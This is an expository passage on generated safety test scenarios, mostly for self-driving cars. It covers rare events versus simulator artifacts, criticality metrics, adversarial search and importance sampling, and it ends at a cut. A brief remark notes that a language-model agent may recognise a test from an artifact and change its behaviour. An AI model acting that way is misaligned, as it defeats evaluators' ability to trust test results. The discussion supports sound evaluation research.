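# Telling rare but plausible events from impossible artifacts in generated AI safety tests

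## Generated test scenarios and the two mistakes evaluators can make

A test scenario is a starting situation and how the surroundings behave over time. Evaluators place an AI system, the tested agent, in the scenario and watch what it does. The agent may be the software of a self-driving car, or a language model that can read files, send email and use other tools. Engineers used to write most scenarios by hand or copy them from records of real use. They now increasingly rely on a generator, a model or search procedure that produces scenarios automatically. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found 91 studies of generative AI for testing driving systems alone, and a clear upward trend in publications.

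Some generated scenarios show a tail event, which is possible but very unlikely in real use. Others contain an artifact, a feature that comes from the generator or simulator and could not occur in reality. Both tend to look strange and can make the tested agent fail. To use a failure as evidence about the real world, an evaluator has to know which one caused it.

### Why evaluators generate scenarios

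Serious failures are rare, and driving has the best data on how rare. The US road-safety agency NHTSA estimates that 1.10 people died per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, or about one every 91 million miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 0.01 crashes per million miles that caused serious injury or worse, or about three in total, against a benchmark of 0.21 per million miles for human drivers in the same areas. An evaluator can learn almost nothing from three crashes about how the car would handle a truck coming the wrong way or a child running out from behind a van.

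Liu and Feng (2022) write in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that validating a driving system at the level of human drivers takes hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Each substantial software update also weakens the evidence from earlier miles, because a different version drove them.

Extra recorded data helps less than one might expect. Liu and Feng show this for training, where a learning system adjusts itself by averaging a correction signal over many samples. Suppose that only a share ρ of the samples, the dangerous moments, carries a useful signal, and that the corrections from ordinary driving average out to zero. The ordinary samples then add noise but no information. If individual corrections are about as large in ordinary driving as in dangerous moments, the average over all samples has at least 1/ρ times the variance of an average that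 sets the ordinary samples to zero. In Liu and Feng's example, ρ is one in a million, so the variance is at least a million times larger. They want the data to include near misses as well as crashes, because a system also has to learn from the crashes it avoided.

### What a generator produces

In *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, Ding, Xu and colleagues define a driving scenario as a combination of three sets. The first contains the static environment, such as the shape of the road, the signs and the traffic lights. The second contains the starting positions and properties of everything that moves, and the third contains what those things do over time. A generator can fill in any of the three.

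The generator's output depends on which part of the car's software the evaluator wants to test. To test the part that plans a route and controls the car, the generator only needs to supply the movements of the background vehicles, meaning all simulated road users other than the tested car. It can give each one either a trajectory, which is a fixed path with a time for every point, or a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next movement from what is happening around it. Ding and colleagues note that trajectories are easier to control and policies more flexible. The choice also affects realism, because a background vehicle on a fixed path keeps going even if the tested car brakes in front of it, and may drive into its rear. In a closed-loop test, where the simulated world responds to what the tested car does, the background vehicle at least has a chance to brake too.

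To test the software that recognises objects, the generator has to simulate the car's sensor data, including camera images and point clouds from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes such a generator. A world model is a learned model that generates what an agent would observe next, given its actions. Waymo adapted its own from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind had trained on a very large and varied set of videos, so it can depict things that Waymo's cars have never encountered. Engineers control it with a text prompt, a road layout or a set of driving inputs. Its generated scenes include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road.

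Waymo describes simulating the "impossible" (the quotation marks are Waymo's), but the word covers quite different things. Elephants do walk on roads, though rarely in San Francisco. Snow on a palm-lined street in a tropical city, also on Waymo's list, is harder to classify as rare or impossible.

A language-model agent's surroundings are mostly text, which a generator has to write. The generator is often an auditor, a second language model that plays both the user and the environment. To test an agent that handles a company's email, the auditor invents the company, its staff and the documents in its shared folder, and writes the employer's instructions. It also makes up the reply to each tool call, such as a confirmation that a message was sent, though none was. In real use, this material would come from actual people and working programs, which keep track of the facts even when no one is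 paying attention, whereas the auditor has to keep the details consistent by itself.

### Four faults that differ from rarity

A generated scenario may contain physically impossible motion, such as a car shifting sideways faster than its tyres' grip allows or two vehicles passing through each other. Language models are prone to this when they write driving scenarios, because a description can read well even when the motion it describes is impossible. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, give the example of trajectories that no vehicle could follow.

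A crash that no driver could avoid is a different fault, since every movement in it may be physically possible. Ding and colleagues mention a child who runs into the lane after a ball. If the child appears 40 metres ahead of a slow car, the scenario tests the driver, but at one metre the driver has no time to react. Unavoidable crashes also happen on real roads, so they are not always artifacts. For example, a driver waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind. An unavoidable crash is a fault when it is used to test whether the agent can avoid crashes.

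Another fault is behavior no real person would show. Many generators use adversarial search, which adjusts the background vehicles until the tested car fails. Ding and colleagues observe that scenarios found this way are likely to violate basic traffic rules. Real drivers break those rules too, so a violation alone does not make a scenario unrealistic. A scenario is more doubtful when a background vehicle behaves as if its only purpose were to hit the tested car, for example by abandoning its route and crossing three lanes to reach it. Even this is physically possible, and someone may have done it once, so this fault has the least definite boundary of the four.

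A simulator error can spoil an otherwise sound scenario. The program may register a collision between cars that never touched, or give a wet road the grip of a dry one. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, describe two further problems in learned simulators. Small errors accumulate over a long run until the simulated scene no longer resembles anything in the training data. A world model can also produce convincing images in which other road users react wrongly, especially once the tested car departs from the path of the car in the original recording. They add that adversarial search can exploit such weaknesses. This is unsurprising, because the search is scored on the failures it finds, and a failure caused by the simulator counts the same as one caused by the agent.

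Language-model tests have rough counterparts to all four. The counterpart to broken physics is a contradiction, such as a tool reporting that it deleted a file when the next listing still shows it. A scenario may leave the agent no harmless option, including refusing or asking a question. The simulated user may implausibly explain a criminal plan in full and attach the passwords. The software that connects the auditor to the agent may garble or drop a message. Contradictions are easy to state but harder to check than motion, because no equations describe how an office should behave.

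Rarity is separate from these four faults, so how strange a scenario seems is a poor guide to whether it has one. An event's rarity depends on how often it occurs in real use. A scenario with none of the faults can still describe something that happens once in a billion miles, and a commonplace scene, such as two cars queuing at a junction, can contain a simulator error.

### The two mistakes

One mistake is to count an artifact as a failure of the agent. Blaming the agent for a crash that nobody could have avoided is the same mistake, even if the crash could happen. Engineers then waste time looking in the agent for a defect that is in the test. They also report too high a failure rate, which may hold back a system that is safer than the drivers it would replace.

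The faulty scenarios do more damage if the engineers train the agent on them. Liu and Feng point out that a system becomes over-conservative when it overestimates the probability that others will behave dangerously. Ding and colleagues expect much the same from training against worst cases. A car that brakes hard whenever a neighbouring car drifts towards the lane marking endangers the car behind it. The equivalent in a language model would be treating ordinary requests as traps. Unlike a car, a language model may also recognise from an artifact that it is in a test, and this evaluation awareness may change its behaviour.

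The opposite mistake is to discard a real tail event as unrealistic. The agent then goes into use with a weakness that a test had found or could have found. Hardly any driver meets an event that occurs once in ten million miles, so an evaluator whose intuition comes from one person's share of driving may well think it absurd in a simulation. But the agent drives a whole fleet, which would meet the event about 27 times over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

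Discarded events are also harder to discover afterwards. Someone can replay a suspicious failure and find the fault in the simulator. If a filter removes the scenario before the test, evaluators have no failure to replay and may not learn of the problem until an accident happens.

A stricter filter makes the first of these errors less common and the second more common. Rahmani and colleagues say the central challenge for methods that generate dangerous scenarios is the trade-off between validity and criticality (how dangerous a scenario is). The search drifts into unrealistic behaviour without strong constraints, but it may miss genuine edge cases if the constraints are too conservative. There is also no agreed way to set the filter. Zhou and colleagues found that earlier reviews consistently named scenario validation as a major challenge and cited the lack of standard measures of quality.

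### One cut-in, four versions

A single traffic situation can carry most of these distinctions. The tested car drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a motorway. A car in the next lane, travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), cuts in ahead of it. A generator has produced four versions:

- **A:** the other car leaves a gap of 20 m.
- **B:** it leaves a gap of 10 m.
- **C:** it leaves a gap of 5 m.
- **D:** it crosses the 3.5 m lane in 0.3 s.

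Scenarios A to C differ only in the gap. D is unusual because of the sideways movement. If the tested car crashes in any of the four, the evaluator has to decide whether the crash counts against it.

### Four views of plausibility

Researchers have proposed four kinds of standard for such decisions. The first treats plausibility as a matter of probability. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses a version of this standard. It starts from the difficulty of defining correct driving, since a car may run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming up behind. It proposes estimating how often a numerical measure of safety falls below a threshold under the distribution of normal traffic conditions. Cut-in C then matters in proportion to how often real drivers do it.

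Others hold that a test is fair as long as it is physically possible and avoidable, however rare the situation. A third group considers a test realistic if a judge cannot tell it from a real record. The last group assesses the simulator before any scenario, and gives its results no weight until someone has checked the simulator against real-world measurements.

Several questions divide these views, and evidence could help answer most of them. The probability view requires a model that can estimate how likely a rare event is, even though such events hardly appear in its training data. The case for strict physical checks and validated simulators depends partly on how many of the failures found so far were artifacts. Resemblance is a useful standard only if judges can tell a strange real event from an invented one. People also disagree about what to do with a test that turns out to be unrealistic,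 since the weakness it exposed in the agent may still be real.

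## Measuring how dangerous a scenario is

Generators usually grade their scenarios with a criticality metric, a formula that turns the positions and speeds of road users into a number for how close a situation is to a crash. Such metrics predate self-driving cars. Crashes at any one junction are too rare to study, so in the late 1960s traffic engineers began to count conflicts as well. The US Federal Highway Administration defines a conflict as a scenario in which two road users will probably collide unless someone takes evasive action, and gives the example of a car cutting in abruptly. *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger* (Hayward, 1972) proposed grading such events by the time left until the two vehicles collide, which is still the most common metric.

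### One car behind another

Take the moment when the other car has just moved into the tested car's lane. Let d be the gap between them in metres, v the speed of the tested car and u the speed of the car ahead, both in metres per second. If both cars hold their speed and stay in lane, then

time to collision = d / (v − u), in seconds.

*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) defines time to collision more generally as the shortest time until contact predicted by a model of future motion, or infinity if the model predicts no contact. Cut-ins A, B and C have a closing speed of 10 m/s and gaps of 20, 10 and 5 m, so their times to collision are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 s.

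How alarming those numbers are depends on which threshold is used. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark of driving scenarios written by language models, sets its limit for an unsafe event at 0.5 s and for a near miss at 1.0 s. C is right on the first limit, B is right on the second, and A is in the safe zone. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) counts anything below 3 s as a sign of near-collision risk, which includes all three.

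Time to collision misleads when speeds match. A car that follows 2 m behind another at 30 m/s, with both at the same speed, has an infinite time to collision, although the slightest braking ahead would cause a crash. Time headway covers this case. It is the time the following car needs to reach the spot where the car ahead is now:

time headway = d / v, in seconds.

The tailgater's headway is 0.07 s. Several countries use headway in their advice to drivers and as a threshold for fines. But headway doesn't depend on the speed of the car ahead, so a 20 m gap at 30 m/s gives a headway of 0.67 s whether that car is moving at 20 m/s or parked. The time to collision is 2.0 s if the car is moving and 0.67 s if it is parked.

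Mamdoohi, Zavareh and colleagues compared several indicators and found that almost every event classed as a conflict by time to collision was also classed as risky by headway, but many events classed as risky by headway were classed as safe by time to collision. Much of this follows from the formulas, since headway, d / v, is never larger than time to collision, d / (v − u), as long as the car ahead is moving forwards.

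Neither time takes account of what the tested car would have to do. Required deceleration does. The tested car has to lose its surplus speed, v − u, before it has used up the gap, so

required deceleration = (v − u)² / 2d, in m/s².

This gives 2.5, 5 and 10 m/s² for A, B and C. The formula assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed. If that car brakes too, the required deceleration increases by that car's deceleration for as long as it is still moving. In cut-in B, if the car ahead brakes gently at 3 m/s², the required deceleration rises from 5 to 8 m/s².

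Whether a deceleration of 8 m/s² counts as hard braking depends on the car and the road. The brake threat number is the required deceleration divided by the maximum the vehicle can achieve, and the steer threat number is the same ratio for sideways acceleration. Both are unitless. A value of 1 or more means that the manoeuvre cannot prevent the crash if the other car moves as assumed.

The table gives these for the three cut-ins, assuming that the tested car can accelerate at up to 8 m/s² in either direction, that both cars are 1.8 m wide and in line, and that the next lane is free. To avoid a collision by steering, the tested car must move 1.8 m sideways within the time to collision, which requires a constant sideways acceleration of 2 × 1.8 / (time to collision)².

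| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 20 m | 10 m | 5 m |
| Time to collision | 2.0 s | 1.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Time headway | 0.67 s | 0.33 s | 0.17 s |
| Required deceleration | 2.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
| Brake threat number | 0.31 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| Required sideways acceleration | 0.9 m/s² | 3.6 m/s² | 14.4 m/s² |
| Steer threat number | 0.11 | 0.45 | 1.8 |

Halving the gap halves the time to collision and doubles the required deceleration, but it quadruples the required sideways acceleration. Steering is the easier way to avoid a collision in A and B, but braking comes closer to working in C. All of these figures assume that the tested car responds instantly, and any reaction time makes them worse because the car uses up part of the gap at full speed. The threat numbers also change with the weather. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of braking, the brake threat number for B is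 1.25 as well.

None of the metrics in the table measures how severe the crash would be. Accident researchers measure severity by delta-v, the change in a vehicle's speed during the impact. Westhofen and colleagues quote a formula from earlier accident research in which the probability that a two-vehicle collision is fatal is roughly (delta-v / 31.74 m/s)⁴. If the tested car never brakes in C and the cars are equally heavy, delta-v is half the closing speed, or 5 m/s, and the probability is about 0.06 percent. Hitting a parked car at 30 m/s triples delta-v and raises the probability to about 5 percent. A metric based only on time would give both crashes the same score if their times to collision were equal.

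### Crossing paths

Time to collision often fails at junctions. The common motion model treats each vehicle as a point moving in a straight line at its current speed, so it predicts a collision only if two vehicles would reach the same spot at the same instant. If one car would clear the junction a fifth of a second before the other arrives, the model predicts no contact and the time to collision is infinite.

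Post-encroachment time suits this case better. It is the time between one road user leaving a shared area and another entering it, here 0.2 s. It requires no prediction because the analyst reads both moments off the completed run, but this also means that it depends on the tested car's behavior as well as the scenario. In the cut-ins, it depends on how hard the tested car brakes, so it can't be calculated from the gap and the speeds alone.

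Post-encroachment time can also mislead. Suppose a car brakes violently, stops at the edge of the junction and waits four seconds before it goes on. The post-encroachment time is over four seconds, which suggests a safe margin even though the car nearly crashed. The meaning of a value also depends on the traffic. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How corner is a corner case* that one second may be extreme where vehicles normally keep well apart but ordinary where they pass closely, so they convert the value into a percentile for the traffic at hand.

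### Choosing a metric for a purpose

Westhofen and colleagues reviewed 43 criticality metrics and sorted them by how much of a run each requires. Scene-level metrics use a single instant, usually with a prediction of what follows. Time to collision, headway, required deceleration and the threat numbers are examples. Scenario-level metrics, such as post-encroachment time, use the whole run. An evaluator can turn any scene-level metric into a scenario-level one by taking its minimum, its average or the time it spends below a limit, though the reviewers saw no basis for calling any of these methods best in general.

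The review then lists eleven properties of a metric and asks experts to match them to the job. Someone who filters a large archive of recorded drives wants a metric that misses few critical events, and can accept false alarms because a later step will remove them. Time to collision works well for filtering motorway recordings and for an automatic emergency brake that watches the car ahead. A search for critical scenarios is more demanding because the metric must rank scenarios, track real danger closely and change only a little when the danger changes a little. Metrics that depend on a predicted collision often lack this last property. The review gives the example of time to brake, the time left in which braking can still prevent the crash. A slight change in the other car's heading can remove the predicted collision, which makes the value jump to infinity although the danger is almost the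 same.

Westhofen and colleagues demonstrate the procedure by choosing metrics for a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic. They first remove metrics meant for pedestrians, then those designed for following another car, including headway. Next they remove time to collision and related metrics, because a simple motion model may not predict a collision for long enough during the turn. Worst time to collision, which considers every movement the two vehicles could physically make, has the opposite problem and barely distinguishes a harmless pass from a close one. Fourteen metrics remain, including post-encroachment time, the required accelerations and both threat numbers.

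Some of these choices are debatable. Required deceleration is defined as zero whenever the motion model predicts no contact, so it should have much the same problem at the junction as time to collision. The reviewers acknowledge that many of their ratings rest on expert judgement because published evidence is lacking.

They also advise combining several metrics, which helps only if the metrics measure different things. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared how metrics rank the same objects in recorded traffic. In one of its two set-ups, every pair of established metrics had a rank correlation above 0.69 in magnitude. A new metric for the sideways effort of an evasive manoeuvre correlated at less than 0.15 with time to collision, headway and required deceleration. An evaluator who already uses time to collision may therefore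 learn less by adding headway than by adding a measure of steering.

None of the eleven properties concerns whether the scenario could occur. The tool came out of the study of real traffic, where everything recorded did occur, so it did not need such a property. The omission matters when a generator produces the traffic.

### The metric as a search target

*Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) shows how a generator can use a metric. The generator simulates scenarios described by a list of parameters, such as the starting positions and speeds of the cars. If the cars never touch, the score is minus the smallest distance between them. If they collide, it is half their relative speed at impact. A miss by 5 m scores −5, a miss by 1 m scores −1, and a collision at a relative speed of 10 m/s scores +5. A genetic algorithm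 then keeps high-scoring scenarios, mixes their parameters, adds small random changes, and simulates and scores the new scenarios. Over many rounds, the scenarios move towards violent crashes.

A graded score of this kind is much more useful to a search than a record of crash or no crash. Most random scenarios end without a crash, and if they all scored zero, the algorithm could not rank a miss by 1 m above a miss by 50 m.

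The score improves as the scenario gets more dangerous, whether or not the scenario could occur. Cut-in D, the lane change in 0.3 s, requires an average sideways speed of nearly 12 m/s, which no tyres would allow. Suppose the other car ends up 10 m ahead of the tested car, still travelling at 20 m/s. From that moment D has the same gap and speeds as B, so it has the same time to collision, headway and required deceleration. D may even score higher over the whole run. An ordinary lane change takes a few seconds, during which the tested car can detect it and begin to slow down. D gives no such warning, so the tested car is likely to come closer or hit harder, and the search will tend to keep D and discard B.

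A metric that measures the sideways movement might not help either. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is one of the fourteen metrics that Westhofen and colleagues kept for the left turn. The cutting-in car has far more sideways jerk in D than in B, but a search that maximises jerk would score D higher for this.

The metric's simplifications can also distort the results. Javanmardi and colleagues treat each car as a point, and note that a more exact version could use the cars' real shapes. When cars are treated as points, two cars driving side by side with their centres 1.5 m apart count as a near miss, although cars 1.8 m wide would already overlap.

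They try to prevent impossible motion by restricting which scenarios the search may consider, and they leave the score unchanged. Every scenario has to satisfy equations for how vehicles move, along with a set of physical and operational limits. They warn that most optimisation studies instead treat a scenario as a set of fixed values, without following it through time, which can produce motion no vehicle could perform. The restriction is only as accurate as those equations and limits, and it does not make the remaining scenarios any more likely to occur.

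Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, measured what happens when a generator of dangerous scenarios has fewer restrictions. Their generator steers one background vehicle towards the tested car. It chooses among the 20 most probable movements under a model of normal driving and avoids those that would leave the tested car no way out. The collision rate is the share of scenarios that end in a crash when the tested car repeats its recorded path, and the solution rate is the share that a driving program gets through when it can react. Without the requirement to leave a way out, the collision rate rose from 0.761 to 0.827 and the solution rate fell from 0.865 to 0.527. When they kept the requirement but widened the choice from 20 movements to 50, the collision rate rose only to 0.794, while the statistical distance between generated and real speeds roughly tripled.

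Cui and colleagues also compared five generators on the same recorded scenes. One of them, Adv-BMT, had the highest collision rate, 0.915, and the lowest solution rate, 0.324. They conclude that most of its crashes were unavoidable. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they measured the solution rate with a single driving program, and a better one might have avoided more of the crashes. Still, an evaluator who ranked the generators by collision rate alone would put Adv-BMT first, even though its crashes are the hardest to interpret.

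Many evaluators rank generators in roughly this way. *CCFM* (2026) combines collision rate and impact speed into a "criticality score". *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to write scenarios, aims for many failures, high criticality and variety. It separately reports how many collisions were avoidable, but calls even that figure weak evidence that a scenario has exposed a correctable weakness.

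Searching for scenarios close to a crash can also produce the same type of collision repeatedly, even when every scenario is possible. In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 100 consecutive steps of an earlier search tool, AV-Fuzzer, and found that most of its collisions were of one type, because the algorithm had found a pattern that scored well and kept generating variations of it. Their tool first searches for scenarios with many conflicts, in which two vehicles reach the same place within a short time of each other, and then tries to turn those conflicts into crashes. On a straight road with Baidu's Apollo driving software, it found up to 12 types of collision in a run, compared with 6 for AV-Fuzzer.

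### Three separate quantities

Criticality, probability and physical possibility can vary largely independently, so a criticality score doesn't show whether a scenario is realistic or an artifact. If the car in D landed 40 m ahead instead of 10 m, the time to collision would be 4 s and the required deceleration 1.25 m/s². The scenario would then be milder than cut-in A on every metric in the table, but still impossible. Tailgating at half a second's headway is dangerous, but commuters see it every day.

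An impossible event has a probability of zero, but a low probability estimate from a model doesn't show that a scenario is impossible. The model may assign a probability close to zero because the scenario breaks physics, or just because nobody had recorded anything like it.

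## The view that plausibility is a matter of probability

On the probability view, every scenario has a natural probability, which is how often it would occur in real use, and a failure matters in proportion to that probability. An evaluator therefore does not have to sort scenarios into realistic and unrealistic ones. A crash in a cut-in that drivers perform once in 10,000 lane changes counts a hundred times as much as a crash in one they perform once in a million. A crash in cut-in D, the impossible lane change, has no weight because its natural probability is zero.

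Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, object to tests that ignore these probabilities. A search for the worst case can expose a weakness, but it doesn't show how often the worst case happens, so it may compare two designs unfairly. A fixed list of test scenarios is also flawed, because manufacturers can tune a car to the list.

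This view also accommodates crashes that nobody could have avoided. Excluding them requires rules for assigning blame, and O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues argue in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that such rules soon become inconsistent, endlessly detailed and subjective. A crash rate needs no such rules because it includes unavoidable crashes at their natural frequency, and the figures for human drivers include them too.

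Serious failures are hard to test for in practice because they are rare. Importance sampling addresses this by testing rare events more often than they occur and then weighting the results to estimate the true failure rate.

### From counting to weighting

Let x be a scenario and p(x) its natural probability. Let I(x) be 1 if the tested car crashes in it and 0 if not. The crash rate r is the sum over all scenarios:

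r = Σ p(x) · I(x)

The crude way to estimate r is to draw n scenarios at their natural frequencies, run them and divide the number of crashes by n. Each test gives 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise, so a single result has a variance of r(1 − r), and the average of n results has a variance of r(1 − r)/n. The relative error is the square root of this variance divided by r. To get it down to a chosen value ε, the evaluator needs

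n = (1 − r) / (r · ε²), or about 1 / (r · ε²) when r is small.

For a relative error of 10 percent, this means running tests until about 100 crashes have happened, however rare crashes are. If the car crashes in 3 out of 100,000 cut-ins, that takes about 3.3 million tests.

Importance sampling draws the scenarios from a different distribution, q(x), in which dangerous ones are more common. Multiplying and dividing the crash rate by q(x) leaves it unchanged:

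r = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · I(x)

The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from q, in which each crash counts as its importance weight, w(x) = p(x)/q(x), instead of 1. The estimate is therefore the sum of the crashes' weights divided by n. It is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is r.

This holds for any q where q(x) is above zero for every scenario x that can occur and in which the car crashes. If q gives such a scenario zero probability, the test can never include it, and the estimate omits its share of the crash rate.

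Suppose that one cut-in in 10,000 leaves a gap of 10 m or less, as B and C do. The evaluator raises this share to one in 10 and otherwise keeps the natural mix. Close cut-ins then have a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. In 1,000 tests, 100 are close cut-ins. The car crashes in 30 of these and in none of the others. The estimated crash rate is

30 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000.

Without the weights, the evaluator would report 3 percent, a thousand times too much.

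Fewer tests are needed because the variance is smaller. The variance of a single weighted result is the average of w²·I, minus r², which is 0.03 × 0.001² − 0.00003², or about 2.9 × 10⁻⁸. Dividing this by r² and ε² gives about 3,200 tests for a relative error of 10 percent, compared with 3.3 million for crude sampling. The 1,000 tests in the example give a relative error of about 18 percent.

### How the weights can mislead

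If the evaluator tested only close cut-ins, about 230 tests would be enough for the same precision. But this q would leave out every crash that begins with a longer gap, so the estimate would be too low if there were any.

Keeping some ordinary cut-ins in the test removes the bias, but the estimate from a single run can still be far off. In the example, 900 of the 1,000 tests are ordinary cut-ins, each with a weight of 0.9999 / 0.9, or about 1.11. Suppose the car has a second weakness and also crashes in one ordinary cut-in out of 100,000. The true crash rate is then 4 in 100,000. The chance that 1,000 tests include a crash of this kind is below 1 percent. If they don't, the estimate stays at about 3 in 100,000, a quarter too low, and nothing in the results reveals the error. If they include one, it adds 1.11 / 1,000 to the estimate, which jumps to about 114 in 100,000, more than 28 times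 the true rate. The estimate is still correct on average over many repetitions, but the evaluator usually runs the test once.

Long scenarios make this much worse, because the weight of a whole run is the product of the weights of its steps. For example, a background vehicle might choose between two manoeuvres at every step. Real drivers choose the first 25 percent of the time and the second 75 percent of the time, but the test uses each half the time, so each step has a weight of either 0.5 or 1.5. After 100 steps, a run with 50 of each manoeuvre has a weight below one millionth, while a few runs have enormous weights. The average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight, which drives the variance, is about five billion.

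### Choosing the test distribution

In theory there is a perfect q. It contains only the scenarios in which the car crashes, in their natural proportions:

q*(x) = p(x) · I(x) / r

Every test would end in a crash with a weight of exactly r, so one test would give the right answer. Nobody can build this distribution, because it requires knowing r and every crash in advance. It is still useful as a target, and the cross-entropy method approaches it in rounds:

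1. Choose a family of distributions with a few adjustable parameters, and start near the natural one.
2. Draw a batch of scenarios and simulate them.
3. Select the most dangerous, for example the worst tenth.
4. Refit the parameters to the selected scenarios, each weighted by its natural probability divided by its probability in the batch.
5. Repeat, with a stricter definition of danger each time, until the selected scenarios are real failures.

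The refitting step picks the member of the family that differs least from the target by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Zhao and colleagues, for example, describe a cut-in partly by the reciprocal of its time to collision. This reciprocal follows an exponential distribution, so the refit can be simple: the new mean is the weighted average over the failures.

Suppose the car has crashed in cut-ins A, B and C, whose reciprocals are 0.5, 1 and 2 per second and whose weights are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.02. The plain average is 1.17 but the weighted average is 0.65, so the next batch contains more cut-ins like A. The cross-entropy method gives A the most weight because real drivers produce it more often, whereas a search that maximises a criticality metric would move towards C.

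### Lane changes and a complete driving system

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to cut-ins. They took 403,581 lane changes from recordings of ordinary driving in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and kept the roughly 174,000 in which the gap was closing. They used these to estimate natural distributions for the other car's speed, the gap and the time to collision. The tested car was a simple computer model with cruise control and an emergency brake based on a 2011 Volvo's.

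The search for conflicts, in which the tested car comes too close, mostly shortened the gaps. A separate search for crashes left the gaps almost as they were and changed the time to collision, which triggers the emergency brake.

Zhao and colleagues' main result is a test 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than driving on the road, but importance sampling accounts for only part of this. To estimate the conflict rate to within 20 percent at 80 percent confidence, they needed 364 simulated lane changes with importance sampling, 16 times fewer than the 5,900 needed with crude sampling. They report a speed-up of about 2,800 for conflicts because they count miles. A driver covers 7.64 miles for each lane change of this kind, while a simulated one takes about 70 metres. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from leaving out the uneventful driving between lane changes. The gain was larger for crashes,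 which required 4,020 simulated miles instead of 47 million. Zhao and colleagues note that importance sampling generally helps more when the event is rarer.

In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues extended the approach from a simple model to a complete driving system, including the software that interprets camera images. Their natural distribution covered driving styles as well as starting positions and speeds. They trained several neural networks to imitate drivers in videos of motorway traffic and treated the differences between the networks as the range of human behaviour. They could then use the cross-entropy method to make the background drivers more dangerous and their positions worse.

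Their test produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as crude sampling did. This is close to the factor of 16, which is a fairer comparison than Zhao's thousands. They also had many more quantities to adjust, and had to restrict the search and work with the logarithms of the weights to keep the calculation stable. The test also ranks the failures it finds by natural probability, so engineers can see which to fix first.

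### Small changes to ordinary traffic

A cut-in involves two cars for a few seconds, but a drive involves hundreds of vehicles that each make a decision every second. If the test changes all of those decisions, the weights become useless. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) changes very few of them. Most crashes involve only one or two vehicles for a short time, so the test needs to alter only one vehicle's behavior at a critical moment. All other vehicles behave naturally, with a weight of 1.

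They call the result a naturalistic and adversarial driving environment. At each step, the simulator looks up how likely every background vehicle is to make each possible manoeuvre, based on recorded driving. It multiplies this natural probability by the estimated chance that the manoeuvre leads to a crash with the tested car. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the adversary for that step. Its manoeuvre then comes from a mixture of two distributions:

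q = ε · (natural probability) + (1 − ε) · (share of the total danger)

Here ε is the share of natural behaviour in the mixture, not the relative error. The table shows the calculation for one step with ε = 0.5 and invented probabilities.

| Manoeuvre | Natural probability | Chance of a crash | Product | Share of danger | Probability in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.989 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4945 | 2 |
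| Brake hard | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| Cut in | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.0004 | 0.8 | 0.4005 | 0.0025 |

The cut-in becomes 400 times more likely, and its weight falls by the same factor. If a manoeuvre has a natural probability of zero, the product is also zero, so the adversary never makes it, however dangerous it would be.

The natural part of the mixture keeps every natural manoeuvre possible, so the estimate is unbiased, and it caps the weight of any step at 1/ε, which is 2 in the table. Feng and colleagues adjusted 5 to 7 manoeuvres per mile, about 1.6 percent of those made near the tested car. Each test covered 400 m, so it contained fewer than two adjusted manoeuvres on average.

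The evaluator cannot see inside the tested car, so they have to calculate the chance of a crash using a stand-in. Feng and colleagues used standard models of how drivers follow and change lanes. A poor stand-in doesn't bias the test's estimate, but it can make the test much less efficient. If the real car has a weakness that the stand-in lacks, the test may not make the scenarios that expose it any more common. Crashes from that weakness are then rare in the test and have high weights, like the crashes in ordinary cut-ins in the earlier example.

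Feng and colleagues tested two driving models on a simulated motorway until the confidence interval for the crash rate was within 30 percent of the estimate. The first model needed 87,400 adversarial tests, about 500 times fewer than the 43.9 million needed in crude simulation. The second was safer, with one crash per 1.54 million miles, and needed 23,200 tests instead of 141 million, about 6,000 times fewer. It crashed in 4.6 percent of the adversarial tests, so the average crash had a weight of about 3.5 millionths. The weighted rates matched those from crude simulation for all five types of crash, within the precision of the test.

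That comparison confirms the weighting but not the simulator, because the same simulator produced both sets of results. The simulator completes every lane change within one second. To cross a 3.5 m lane in that time and end up driving straight, a car needs a sideways acceleration of at least 14 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres allow. The movement is therefore partly an artifact, even though the decision to change lane has a natural probability. The weight depends only on the decision, so it can't correct for this. It also can't correct simulator errors in common scenes, which receive full weight because the scenes are common.

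### Learning when to interfere

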